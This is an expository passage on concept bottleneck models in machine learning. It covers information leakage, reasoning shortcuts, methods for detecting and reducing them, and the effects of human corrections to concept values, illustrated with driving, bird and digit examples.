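Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage increased when the concept loss had a low weight, and when the classifier passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second step too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising the weight of the concept loss reduced leakage in soft models but never eliminated it, and too high a weight sometimes increased it again.

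Park used a simpler test, training models on shuffled concept labels. If a model depends on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. The accuracy of hard concept bottleneck models fell roughly to chance, but a label-free model stayed almost as accurate as with the correct labels, much like the models that kept working after Tapli and colleagues gave their concepts nonsense names.

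### Training the extra information away

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards the network for making each concept recoverable from its assigned value, but nothing penalizes the network for storing other information in that value. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

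Their remedy adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the internal value towards 3 when the concept is true and towards −3 when it is false. Any other variation, such as the difference between red lights with and without an officer, increases the loss. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test it, they left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the internal values removed, beyond what the concepts already explained. The table compares a standard bottleneck model with the strictest version of the new one.

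| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, strict | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

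In the first two rows, the standard models looked perfect, but the concepts alone supported an accuracy of only 25 to 30 percent. Most of the right answers came from information that no concept named. The standard models even retained some hidden properties that were irrelevant to the task.

The penalty barely worked on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult for varied images, which are the ones most users care about.

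Moreau and colleagues instead add an estimate of concepts-task leakage to the training loss. They also replace the linear second step with a layer that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and answer, since a rigid second step encourages leakage. Early in training on news articles, the score for "athletic performance" differed systematically between articles on food, music and technology, though it should have been about equally low for all three. By the end of training, the three groups had nearly the same scores. In a separate comparison, adding the leakage loss cut average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 98.0 percent.

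The full system did less well on photographs of 15 bird species. It identified 79.3 percent correctly, compared with 66.2 percent for independent training and 91.3 percent for a network without a bottleneck. With a larger underlying network, it was still more accurate than independent training but leaked more (0.045 against 0.025).

These figures probably understate leakage. The "true" concept values are again unconfirmed similarity scores, and the measure counts only information beyond what those scores contain. If the similarity score for "athletic performance" already separates food from music for some irrelevant reason, a classifier that copies that score perfectly has zero measured leakage.

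### Swapping classifiers between models

If a classifier's concept values carry extra information that only its own second step has learned to use, that information should become useless when the classifier is paired with another model's second step, which would not have learned to treat 0.61 and 0.64 differently. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training five models separately and pairing each model's concept classifier with the second steps of the others.

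On the bird photographs, swapping hardly mattered. Average accuracy went from 70.7 to 70.2 percent. On artificial images of coloured shapes with five possible answers, the result depended on λ, the weight of the concept loss:

| λ | Original pairs | Swapped pairs | Concept values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

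At the lowest weight, the original pairs were nearly perfect, while the swapped pairs performed at about chance. Checking concept accuracy would also have revealed the problem, because the concepts themselves were close to chance. The test would be more valuable for models like those of Parisini and colleagues, whose concepts were all correct despite heavy leakage.

Training one classifier with five versions of the second step at once, each given a random subset of the concepts, made private codes harder to learn. At a λ of 0.1, this raised the accuracy of swapped pairs from 26 to 49 percent.

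The bird result is only partly reassuring. Swapping can't expose a code that all the models share, and all five classifiers learned from the same majority-vote labels. If they all score wing attributes from the head, as Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based system often did, their second steps remain interchangeable. Leakage is also unlikely in the bird data because the voted attributes almost determine the species, which leaves little for a hidden code to add.

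### Concept embeddings

*Concept embedding models* give up the idea that a concept is a single number. For each concept, the network produces two vectors (lists of numbers), v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a score p. The second step receives the mixture

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

These models are often as accurate as networks without a bottleneck, even when the concept list is short. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is the main reason. The network computes both vectors from the image, and training requires only that they allow the score to be right. The 16 numbers per concept leave plenty of room for other information. On the bird data, removing up to 90 percent of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged, which would be hard to explain if the predictions depended mainly on the concepts. Stronger concept supervision reduces interconcept leakage in ordinary soft models,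 but it increased leakage between concepts in these models.

Almudévar and colleagues found that on MPI3D, concept embeddings removed 43 percent of the uncertainty about the hidden properties, compared with 35 percent for an ordinary network with no concepts.

A decision record could list the scores of such a model, but the second step doesn't use them. The Deep Concept Reasoner raises the same concern. It builds its rules from embeddings, so extra information in the embeddings can affect which rule it applies.

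### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept in advance. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and user studies suggest that people care more about accuracy than about explanations. It is therefore more useful to ask how to control leakage.

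Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Write R for the part of the internal values that isn't tied to any concept. *Sufficiency* requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so that R contains everything in the image X that helps predict the answer Y and is missing from the concepts C. *Localization* requires each concept's own contribution to stay in its own part of the representation. In the driving example, a separate unnamed value would register the officer, and the red-light score would go back to meaning only "red light".

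To encourage this, the training loss also includes the error the model makes when every concept value is replaced with the true one. The model then can't rely on information hidden in the concept values, because the replacement would erase it. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this error achieves sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but the paper suggests that localization follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, and supports this with experiments.

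The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model has those 22 concept values plus 500 unnamed ones, and the other is an independently trained bottleneck with only the 22.

| | With 500 unnamed values | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The first model also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two strict models trained separately. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

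This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to corrupt the concepts, but much weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The model with unnamed values must have been right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the strict model was wrong, and a reader can't tell why from the 22 concepts.

A short concept list may also lose less accuracy than the strict model's low score suggests. On a version of the bird data with 22 concepts, Parisini and colleagues found that a second step using the true concept values identified 83.6 percent of species. If the two lists are similar, much of the shortfall comes from misread concepts and a second step that couldn't adapt to them. A better concept classifier could then recover part of it without leakage.

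Espinosa Zarlenga replies to critics that when concepts are missing, a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either. This reply conflates two kinds of explanation. A strict model with an incomplete concept list can't explain why the right answer is right, but its concept values fully determine the answer it gives, even when that answer is wrong. An auditor usually needs an explanation of the model's own answer. Someone sorting bird photographs would often be better off with a partial explanation and 26 more points of accuracy.

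The paper accepts that leaked information may include accidental patterns that stop working in new conditions, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. That is a fair account of where the problem comes from. However, people often choose a bottleneck precisely to keep such patterns out of the decision, and the paper does not address this objection, which matters for safety.

### What hand-written rules change

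Leaked information affects a decision only if the second step can use it. With thresholded concepts and the hand-written stop rule, 0.61 and 0.64 both become "true" and the car stops. Like a second step swapped in from another model, the rule was not fitted to this classifier's scores. If the classifier learned only from concept labels, its training also did not reward encoding the officer.

Soft concepts pass a little extra information to the rule's output. With a pedestrian score of 0.1, weighted model counting gives a probability of "stop" of 0.649 for the lower red-light score and 0.676 for the higher one. This difference changes the decision only if the designer's cut-off falls between the two probabilities.

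The drawback is that the car stops when the officer waves it on. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the rule is right for 75 percent of images, and improving the classifier cannot raise that figure. But the failure is easy to understand. The record correctly shows a red light, the rule for a red light is to stop, and anyone looking at the image can see that the rule lacks an exception. An engineer can add a concept for the officer, label some images and change the rule. In the leaky system, nobody would know that the decision depended on an officer, or whether a road worker in a bright jacket would have the same effect.

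A designer can estimate this loss of accuracy in advance by running the rule on the true concept values of some labelled images. Any errors come from the rule or the concept list. When the second step is learned, Parisini and colleagues recommend a similar check, training several models for that step, from simple to complex, on the true values. If even the complex ones do poorly, the concept list is incomplete. If no more concepts are available, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with that dataset.

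Training the classifier through the rule removes some of this protection. A fixed rule is the most rigid second step possible, and rigid second steps increased leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments. The stop rule blocks hidden signals, but the classifier can still lower the red-light score to 0.4 whenever it detects an officer. The decision is then correct even though the red-light value is wrong. Thresholding doesn't help, because the true-or-false value is itself wrong. Checking against concept labels would reveal this error, but not a signal hidden in the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, which doesn't affect concept accuracy.

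A designer who needs more accuracy than the list allows could combine a hand-written rule with a side channel of the kind Espinosa Zarlenga defends. If the side channel can override the rule, the car is no longer guaranteed to stop whenever the classifier reports a pedestrian. A side channel that can only add stops would preserve that guarantee and might catch hazards missing from the list, such as a fallen tree. It would not help with the officer, because in that case the extra information has to cancel a stop.

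## Right decisions from wrong concepts

A concept classifier trained through the stop rule, without concept labels, could swap its two hazards, labeling pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car would still stop and go correctly, but the decision record would give a false reason for stopping whenever an image showed only one of the two hazards.

This is a *reasoning shortcut*. Unlike a random misreading, it is systematic, and unlike leakage, it makes the concept value itself wrong.

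### The swap, and a rule that makes it dangerous

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a relabelling of concepts. Let g stand for the true concept values in an image, β for the rule, and α for the function that turns the true values into the ones the classifier reports. A perfect classifier has α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

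for every combination g in the training data. The stop rule joins "pedestrian" and "red light" with "or", and the order of the two makes no difference, so the swap satisfies this equation for every possible image.

Wrong concepts become a problem when someone reuses the classifier with another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

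| What the image shows | What the classifier reports | Car | Ambulance, correct decision | Ambulance, actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty junction and drives at a pedestrian. Testing the car's decisions would not have revealed the problem, because they were all correct. Even a valid proof that the ambulance always stops when the classifier reports a pedestrian would not protect this pedestrian, because the classifier does not report one.

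The shortcut does no harm if the rule never changes and nobody reads the records. But people choose this design largely to read or reuse the concepts.

### Counting the alternatives

Anyone who knows the rule and the combinations of concepts in the training data can count the shortcuts before training a network. The formula comes from the 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues, with 1 subtracted here to leave out the correct mapping:

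number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping α that the network could learn. The bracket is 1 if the mapping gets every decision right and 0 otherwise.

If the training data for the stop rule include all eight combinations of its three concepts, a mapping can turn each of the six "stop" combinations into any of the six, and each of the two "go" combinations into either of the two, without changing the decision. There are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 such mappings, and only one is correct. Most of the others are probably too strange for a network to learn, but a network could learn the swap.

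Digit sums leave fewer alternatives if the network reads each digit separately. Suppose the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the first pair as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten options, and the second as any two that add up to 5, which gives six. So 60 mappings fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

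### Why more final labels don't settle it

More photographs of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would not remove any of the 59 shortcuts, because they all get those sums right. New combinations can remove shortcuts. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly, which removes the remaining shortcuts.

For the stop rule, the swap will still fit even if the training data includes every possible mix of lights and pedestrians.

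In a 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues tested complete training sets on two tasks, computing the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits. For each of three systems, they collected 30 runs with nearly perfect decisions and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
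| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each bit or digit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifiers usually learned shortcuts, even though the data were complete and the rules were correct. Changing the logic didn't help much, because a classifier that assigns full confidence to the wrong values can satisfy the rule under all three systems.

A network given both digits at once can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. Processing each digit separately prevented this error, but the remedy doesn't suit every task. With two bits instead of three, a network that processes each bit separately can still read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and get every parity right. Dashcam images are also hard to divide up, because the system would first have to find the pedestrians and the lights.

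Even a model that processes each digit separately can learn the wrong concepts if its training data has gaps. In another test, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The Semantic Loss model got almost every sum right, with an F1 of 99.3 out of 100, but misread almost every digit, with an F1 of 0.2.

### When final labels are enough

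Concepts are *identifiable* if every model with the best possible predictions also has the right concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues gave conditions for this in 2025, extending the 2023 analysis. Each image must have one definite set of true concept values, those values must determine the answer, and there must be no shortcuts.

That count covers only mappings that output definite values, so another condition must rule out blends of several mappings. If the classifier divides its belief between two combinations of concept values that lead to different answers, the rule layer must be less confident than it would be if the classifier were certain of one of them. Weighted model counting meets this condition, but whether fuzzy logic does depends on the operators.

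The 2025 work also covers models that learn the second step, where the problem is worse. If the classifier swaps any two concepts, a learned second step can swap them back, so the decisions stay right whatever the true rule is. Final labels alone therefore cannot rule out such a swap. A hand-written rule at least excludes swaps that would change its output.

Marconato and colleagues explain another result, which Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 for systems in which one network reads each of k objects separately. In these systems, small decision errors imply small concept errors if giving all k objects the same value produces a different answer for each value. Digit sums meet this condition because, for example, 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but the parity of two bits doesn't, because 0 and 0 give the same parity as 1 and 1. The guarantee is also rather loose, since the bound on concept error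 shrinks only with the k-th root of the decision error. For two digits, a hundredfold cut in decision errors, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, lowers the bound only tenfold.

### Checking and repairing a set of rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a logic puzzle. In its main example, a network has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments of meanings to outputs satisfy both rules. One is the intended assignment, and the other seven are shortcuts. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

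A natural first check for shortcuts is to swap two values and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can be one even when every swap breaks the rules. Suppose the only rules about a traffic light are that amber follows green, red follows amber, and green follows red. Swapping any two colours breaks the order, yet a classifier that calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green" obeys every rule.

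Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but showing that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of mappings. No known method does this efficiently for every set of rules, and none can exist unless P equals NP. Counting the shortcuts is harder still (#P-complete), and finding the smallest repair from a given list of constraints is NP-hard.

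These are worst cases. In practice, the researchers' program searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less. The four arithmetic tasks had between 1 and 35 shortcuts, and one or two added constraints removed them all. The program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts for each of the other four tasks, two on driving and two on geometric objects. For these four, the researchers used only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

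Each added constraint fixes one output to its intended value, so in practice a person has to supply a concept label. BDD-OIA, the driving task that the stop rule comes from, became free of shortcuts only after the program had fixed all 21 concepts, when the rules no longer helped determine what the concepts meant.

The program never repaired SDD-OIA, the computer-generated version, within 100 rounds. Each round should fix a new concept, and there are only 21, so the failure may come from the implementation rather than the task.

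### What symmetry explains

Takemura and colleagues also describe shortcuts in terms of symmetries, which are relabellings that turn every valid assignment into another valid one. Rotating the traffic light colours is an example. If a symmetry connects two shortcuts, they are the same mistake under different names, so an engineer can deal with them together.

Xu (2026) found in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this definition doesn't fit half of the benchmarks. The definition applies the same relabelling to every concept, so all concepts must have the same possible values. That works for digits but not for CLE4EVR, a task about rendered objects in which colour has two values and shape has three.

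One workaround is to add dummy values until the numbers of values match. On CLE4EVR, the definition then leaves 90.91 percent of pairs of solutions unexplained by any symmetry, and the result depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the attributes. When Xu instead gave each concept its own relabelling, the unexplained share fell to zero.

For yes-or-no concepts, the only relabelling is to flip the value. If a rule requires exactly one of two concepts, the valid combinations are "yes, no" and "no, yes". Flipping both concepts turns each combination into the other, so symmetry explains the ambiguity. The label "stop" allows three combinations of pedestrian and red light, and any flip turns one of them into "no, no", which the label excludes. An engineer who looked only for this kind of symmetry would miss the ambiguity in the stop rule.

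In Xu's 40,000 evaluations of trained models on digit arithmetic, the models got the right answer from the wrong digits 94 times, always in multiplications by 0. The product is then 0 whatever the other digit is, so the label gives no information about that digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all such mistakes occurred in multiplications by 7 instead. Similarly, under the stop rule, the label gives no information about the light when there is a pedestrian.

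These 94 cases aren't all evidence of a learned relabelling. Xu calculated from each model's rate of confusing each digit that independent misreadings would produce 6.2 such cases per model. The observed figure was 9.4, so about a third of the cases need some other explanation.

### Concept labels, extra tasks and extra rules

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried this with DeepProbLog on the full BDD-OIA task, which has four possible actions. In some versions they also added an entropy term, which encourages the classifier to use all the concept values instead of only a few.

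| Training | Decision F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Final labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Final and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Final and concept labels, entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered decision F1 by about 3 points. A designer who chose a model by decision F1 would pick the one in the second row, whose concept predictions are considerably worse than those of the model in the fourth. Without concept labels, the classifier often output the same combination of concepts for every image with a given action.

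Even with labels, concept F1 stayed near 60, partly because annotators had marked the concepts needed for turning left as absent in many images where they were present. In theory, a flexible network can get every labelled combination of concepts right and still misread the others, so in the worst case the labels must cover all combinations. Xu found that one of the 21 concepts, "road clear", follows from four of the others. The remaining 20 still have more than a million combinations, though far fewer occur on real roads.

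It takes less effort to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. A mapping then has to give correct answers on all the tasks, which rules out many shortcuts. On a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues trained each system to predict the sum, the product or both.

| Final labels | Digit F1, DeepProbLog | Digit F1, Semantic Loss | Digit F1, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
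| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The choice of digit pairs still matters. With only 4 and 5 as one pair and 3 and 2 as the other, the sum and product together leave four possible mappings, because swapping the digits within a pair changes neither. The 2026 overview incorrectly states that only the correct mapping remains. A pair with a repeated digit, or one that mixes digits from both pairs, would help settle the order.

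For driving, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light can't both be present. If an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, a classifier that labels the pedestrian as a red light breaks this rule. This should make the swap much harder to learn, but a flexible network could still confuse pedestrians and red lights whenever no green light is visible. Real junctions can have several lights for different lanes, so the rule would need careful wording.

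Some other remedies work only on certain shortcuts. For example, designers can require that the concepts contain enough information to reconstruct the image. This prevents the network from reading 3 and 5 as the same digit, but not from reading every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3.

### One labelled image per concept

*Prototypes* make a small number of concept labels more effective. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each concept's labelled examples. It then assigns a new image to the concept whose average is closest to the image's own list. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that, if the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels would.

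*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simpler way to train such a system. For example, if the label is a sum of 10, nine pairs of digits fit it. The system scores each pair by how closely the two images resemble the labelled digits, then trains the network towards the pairs with the highest scores. The rules only determine which pairs fit the label, so nobody has to convert them into a differentiable formula for each new task.

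The researchers tested it on sums with restricted training pairs and on small sudoku boards, where the final label is whether the board is valid. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Digits (sums) | Sums | Digits (sudoku) | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar search, no labelled digits | 27.3 | 5.1 | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| Earlier prototype method | 85.4 | 73.8 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
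| New method | 96.4 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 89.8 |

Sudoku is a particularly clear case of a shortcut, because swapping all the 1s and 2s on a valid board gives another valid board. This helps explain how a system could judge three quarters of the boards correctly while misreading two thirds of the digits. In the sums task, the numbers in each training pair were both even or both odd, while each test pair had one even and one odd number. The system without labelled digits did badly on the test pairs, much as the ambulance does under its new rule.

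Going from 27 to 96 percent with one labelled image per digit is a large gain for very little work. The method and the earlier prototype method did about equally well on sudoku and on a third task with geometric shapes, so the main advantages over the prototype method are simplicity and shorter training.

Driving is likely to be harder, because pedestrians vary more in appearance than images of the same digit and take up only part of a cluttered scene. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA for future work. According to Marconato and colleagues, no remedy tried on that task, including prototypes and concept labels, has removed all the shortcuts.

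### One of the two, but which?

If shortcuts remain, the system can at least report which concepts are ambiguous. But standard training tends to produce high confidence in concepts that the labels don't determine, partly because of the independence assumption.

Suppose an image shows a single hazard, and the network has no basis for choosing between the labels "pedestrian" and "red light". The right output would give each possibility a probability of 0.5, as in the third column of this table. The fourth column shows the result of giving each concept a separate score of 0.5.

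| Pedestrian | Red light | Intended probability | Separate scores of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the scores spreads the probability over all four combinations. No other pair of scores produces the third column either. Each concept is present half the time in that column, so both scores have to be 0.5.

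When the red shape could be a light or a coat, scores of 0.5 for each are the fairest available, but they give "stop" a probability of only 0.75, so the loss penalizes them. The probability reaches 1 only if at least one score is 1, so training pushes at least one score toward 1 with no evidence about which it should be. According to Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that models with independent concepts can't represent this kind of ambiguity for most rule layers.

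### BEARS and neurosymbolic diffusion models

BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several concept classifiers, usually five to ten, and averages their outputs. Each classifier still treats the concepts as independent, but an extra term in the training loss encourages the classifiers to find different concept values that fit the same final labels. For example, one might classify every hazard as a red light and another might classify them all as pedestrians. Both lead to correct decisions, so their average does too.

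For the single hazard, averaging these two classifiers gives exactly the intended probabilities in the table. When the rules and data determine a concept's value, the classifiers agree and the average stays confident. But the average has to cover whole combinations of concepts, because a decision record that listed only "pedestrian 0.5, red light 0.5" would lose the information that exactly one of them is present.

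The uncertainty also shows which concepts are worth labelling. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the concepts BEARS is least certain about reduces shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's uncertainty. Agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

*Neurosymbolic diffusion models*, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper, need only one network. The model starts with every concept hidden and fills in the values over several steps, where each step depends on the values already filled in. For the single hazard, it might first set "pedestrian" to yes or no with equal probability, then set "red light" to the opposite. Over many runs, each of the two combinations comes up about half the time.

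The diffusion model is trained to fill in the hidden concepts, get the final answer right and keep the concept values varied. In experiments, it matched or beat BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy in new conditions.

Within a single step, the model still treats the concepts as independent, so it can reuse existing methods for applying rules. If it filled in "pedestrian" and "red light" in the same step, it could again output both or neither. Using fewer steps to save time may therefore bring back some of the original problem.

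## Correcting concepts by hand, and whether people benefit

When a concept value looks wrong, a person can replace it and rerun the rules to get a new decision. This is called an *intervention*, and it is the most direct way for a reader to act on a decision record.

In the first driving example, the network output 0.9 for red light and 0.2 for pedestrian, so the car stopped. Suppose someone sees that the "red light" in the image is a shop sign and sets the red-light score to 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule now gives "go". With weighted model counting, the probability of "stop" falls from 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 to 0.2, which is the pedestrian score.

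An intervention changes the system's value for a concept, not the concept itself. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling, which they suppose is common in arthritic knees but does not cause arthritis. Making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting the model when it misses swelling could still improve its arthritis grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis.

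### Corrections from an answer key

In 2020, Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of corrections by having a program, rather than people, replace the model's concept values with the labels in the dataset. On the knee x-rays, the program corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order, and the first two corrections cut the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Independently trained models did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best after all ten corrections. Their second step had learned from true concept values, which the corrections supplied. Corrections helped less when the second step was linear, even though those models were about as accurate beforehand, and this result is still unexplained. Accuracy without corrections is therefore a poor guide to how much corrections will help.

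For the birds, the program corrected related concepts together, as if a person had named the wing colour. A large gain required several groups of corrections, partly because the program chose the groups at random. The jointly trained model, which had been the most accurate bottleneck, did not improve. Its second step used unbounded scores, so the program had to choose an extreme score for "true" or "false". A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error without corrections was 22.4 percent instead of 19.9.

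Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic, because the program never misidentified a feature and all birds of a species shared the same labels. They also write that only studies with people could show whether a radiologist and a model together outperform either alone.

### When a true correction makes the decision worse

In one of the four invented driving images, the classifier mistook a pedestrian for a red light, and the car correctly stopped. A reader who spots only one of the two errors may make things worse:

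| Correction | Red light | Pedestrian | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Stop (correct) |
| Red light only | No | No | Go (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | Yes | Yes | Stop (correct) |
| Both | No | Yes | Stop (correct) |

The two errors had offset each other, so removing the false red light sends the car towards the pedestrian.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often corrections do harm in models with a learned second step and a side channel of unnamed values. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

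harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average loss on the final decision after a program sets the concepts in S to their true values, and R(∅) is the average loss without corrections.

Researchers trained models on bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The training objective included the extra term that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, which rewards right answers when all the concepts have their true values. The models did slightly better with all 50 concepts corrected than with none. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting point before all the concepts were corrected, so a person who corrects only a few could leave the model doing worse than before.

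Most of these rises were small. The largest rise in each model averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from correcting every concept in models trained without the extra term (0.0198). These figures are averages over many photographs, so the effect on a single photograph could be much larger.

Verghese and colleagues reduced the harm by adding another penalty, applied whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. The largest rise in loss fell to 0.0004, and the share of correction orders with at least one harmful step fell to 51.4 percent, while species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. They also prove that a model can meet Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage almost exactly and still do arbitrarily worse after a correction.

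They attribute this to the second step learning to rely on particular combinations of concept values and unnamed values, including the classifier's usual errors. Correcting one value and leaving the rest can produce a combination that never occurred in training. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of what the task required, but unfamiliar combinations can arise even with a complete list.

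### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that some models respond badly to corrections when conditions change and the classifier starts to fail, which is when corrections should be most useful. They tested concept embedding models, which allow information to leak. On bird photographs, with a quarter of the usual concepts, adding noise to 5 percent of the pixels cut accuracy from 74 to 24 percent.

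A person can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy image. But even after a program had corrected all of them, the embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, because the noise had also distorted the leaked information, which the corrections left in place. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. Plain bottleneck models were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones once all their concepts were correct, because only the corrected concepts, each set to a fixed value, reach the second step.

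To limit the harm from leaked information, MixCEM gives each concept a fixed part and an image-dependent part. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept score p, equal to 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Scores tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so this reduces the leaked information where it is least reliable. With corrections on noisy images, MixCEM improved on concept embedding models by up to about 48 percent. It can still fail if the image is so degraded that an expert can't recognise the concepts either.

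### Passing a correction on to related concepts

Ordinary bottleneck models change only the value that a person corrects. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, describe a model that also updates related concepts. A person first draws a graph of which concepts cause which, and a program compiles it into a circuit. After a correction, the circuit calculates how likely the other concepts are, but without using the image. The network's scores use the image but ignore the correction. The model combines the two for each combination of concept values:

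combined probability ∝ (network's probability)^(1 − α) × (circuit's probability)^α

Suppose a driving system has the concepts "roadworks" and "lane closed", and 90 percent of roadworks close a lane. In fog, the network misses the roadworks and gives "lane closed" a score of 0.2. When a person sets "roadworks" to true, an ordinary bottleneck model leaves the "lane closed" score at 0.2. With α = 0.5, the combined model raises it to √(0.2 × 0.9) / (√(0.2 × 0.9) + √(0.8 × 0.1)) = 0.6.

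On ordinary test images, Chen and Zhao's model was about as accurate as its rivals on most datasets. It did much better than them when Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down, which cut concept accuracy on handwritten digits from over 92 percent to below 20 percent. It was 23 points ahead of the second-best model at adding the digits after one correction, and 24 points ahead on photographs of faces after two.

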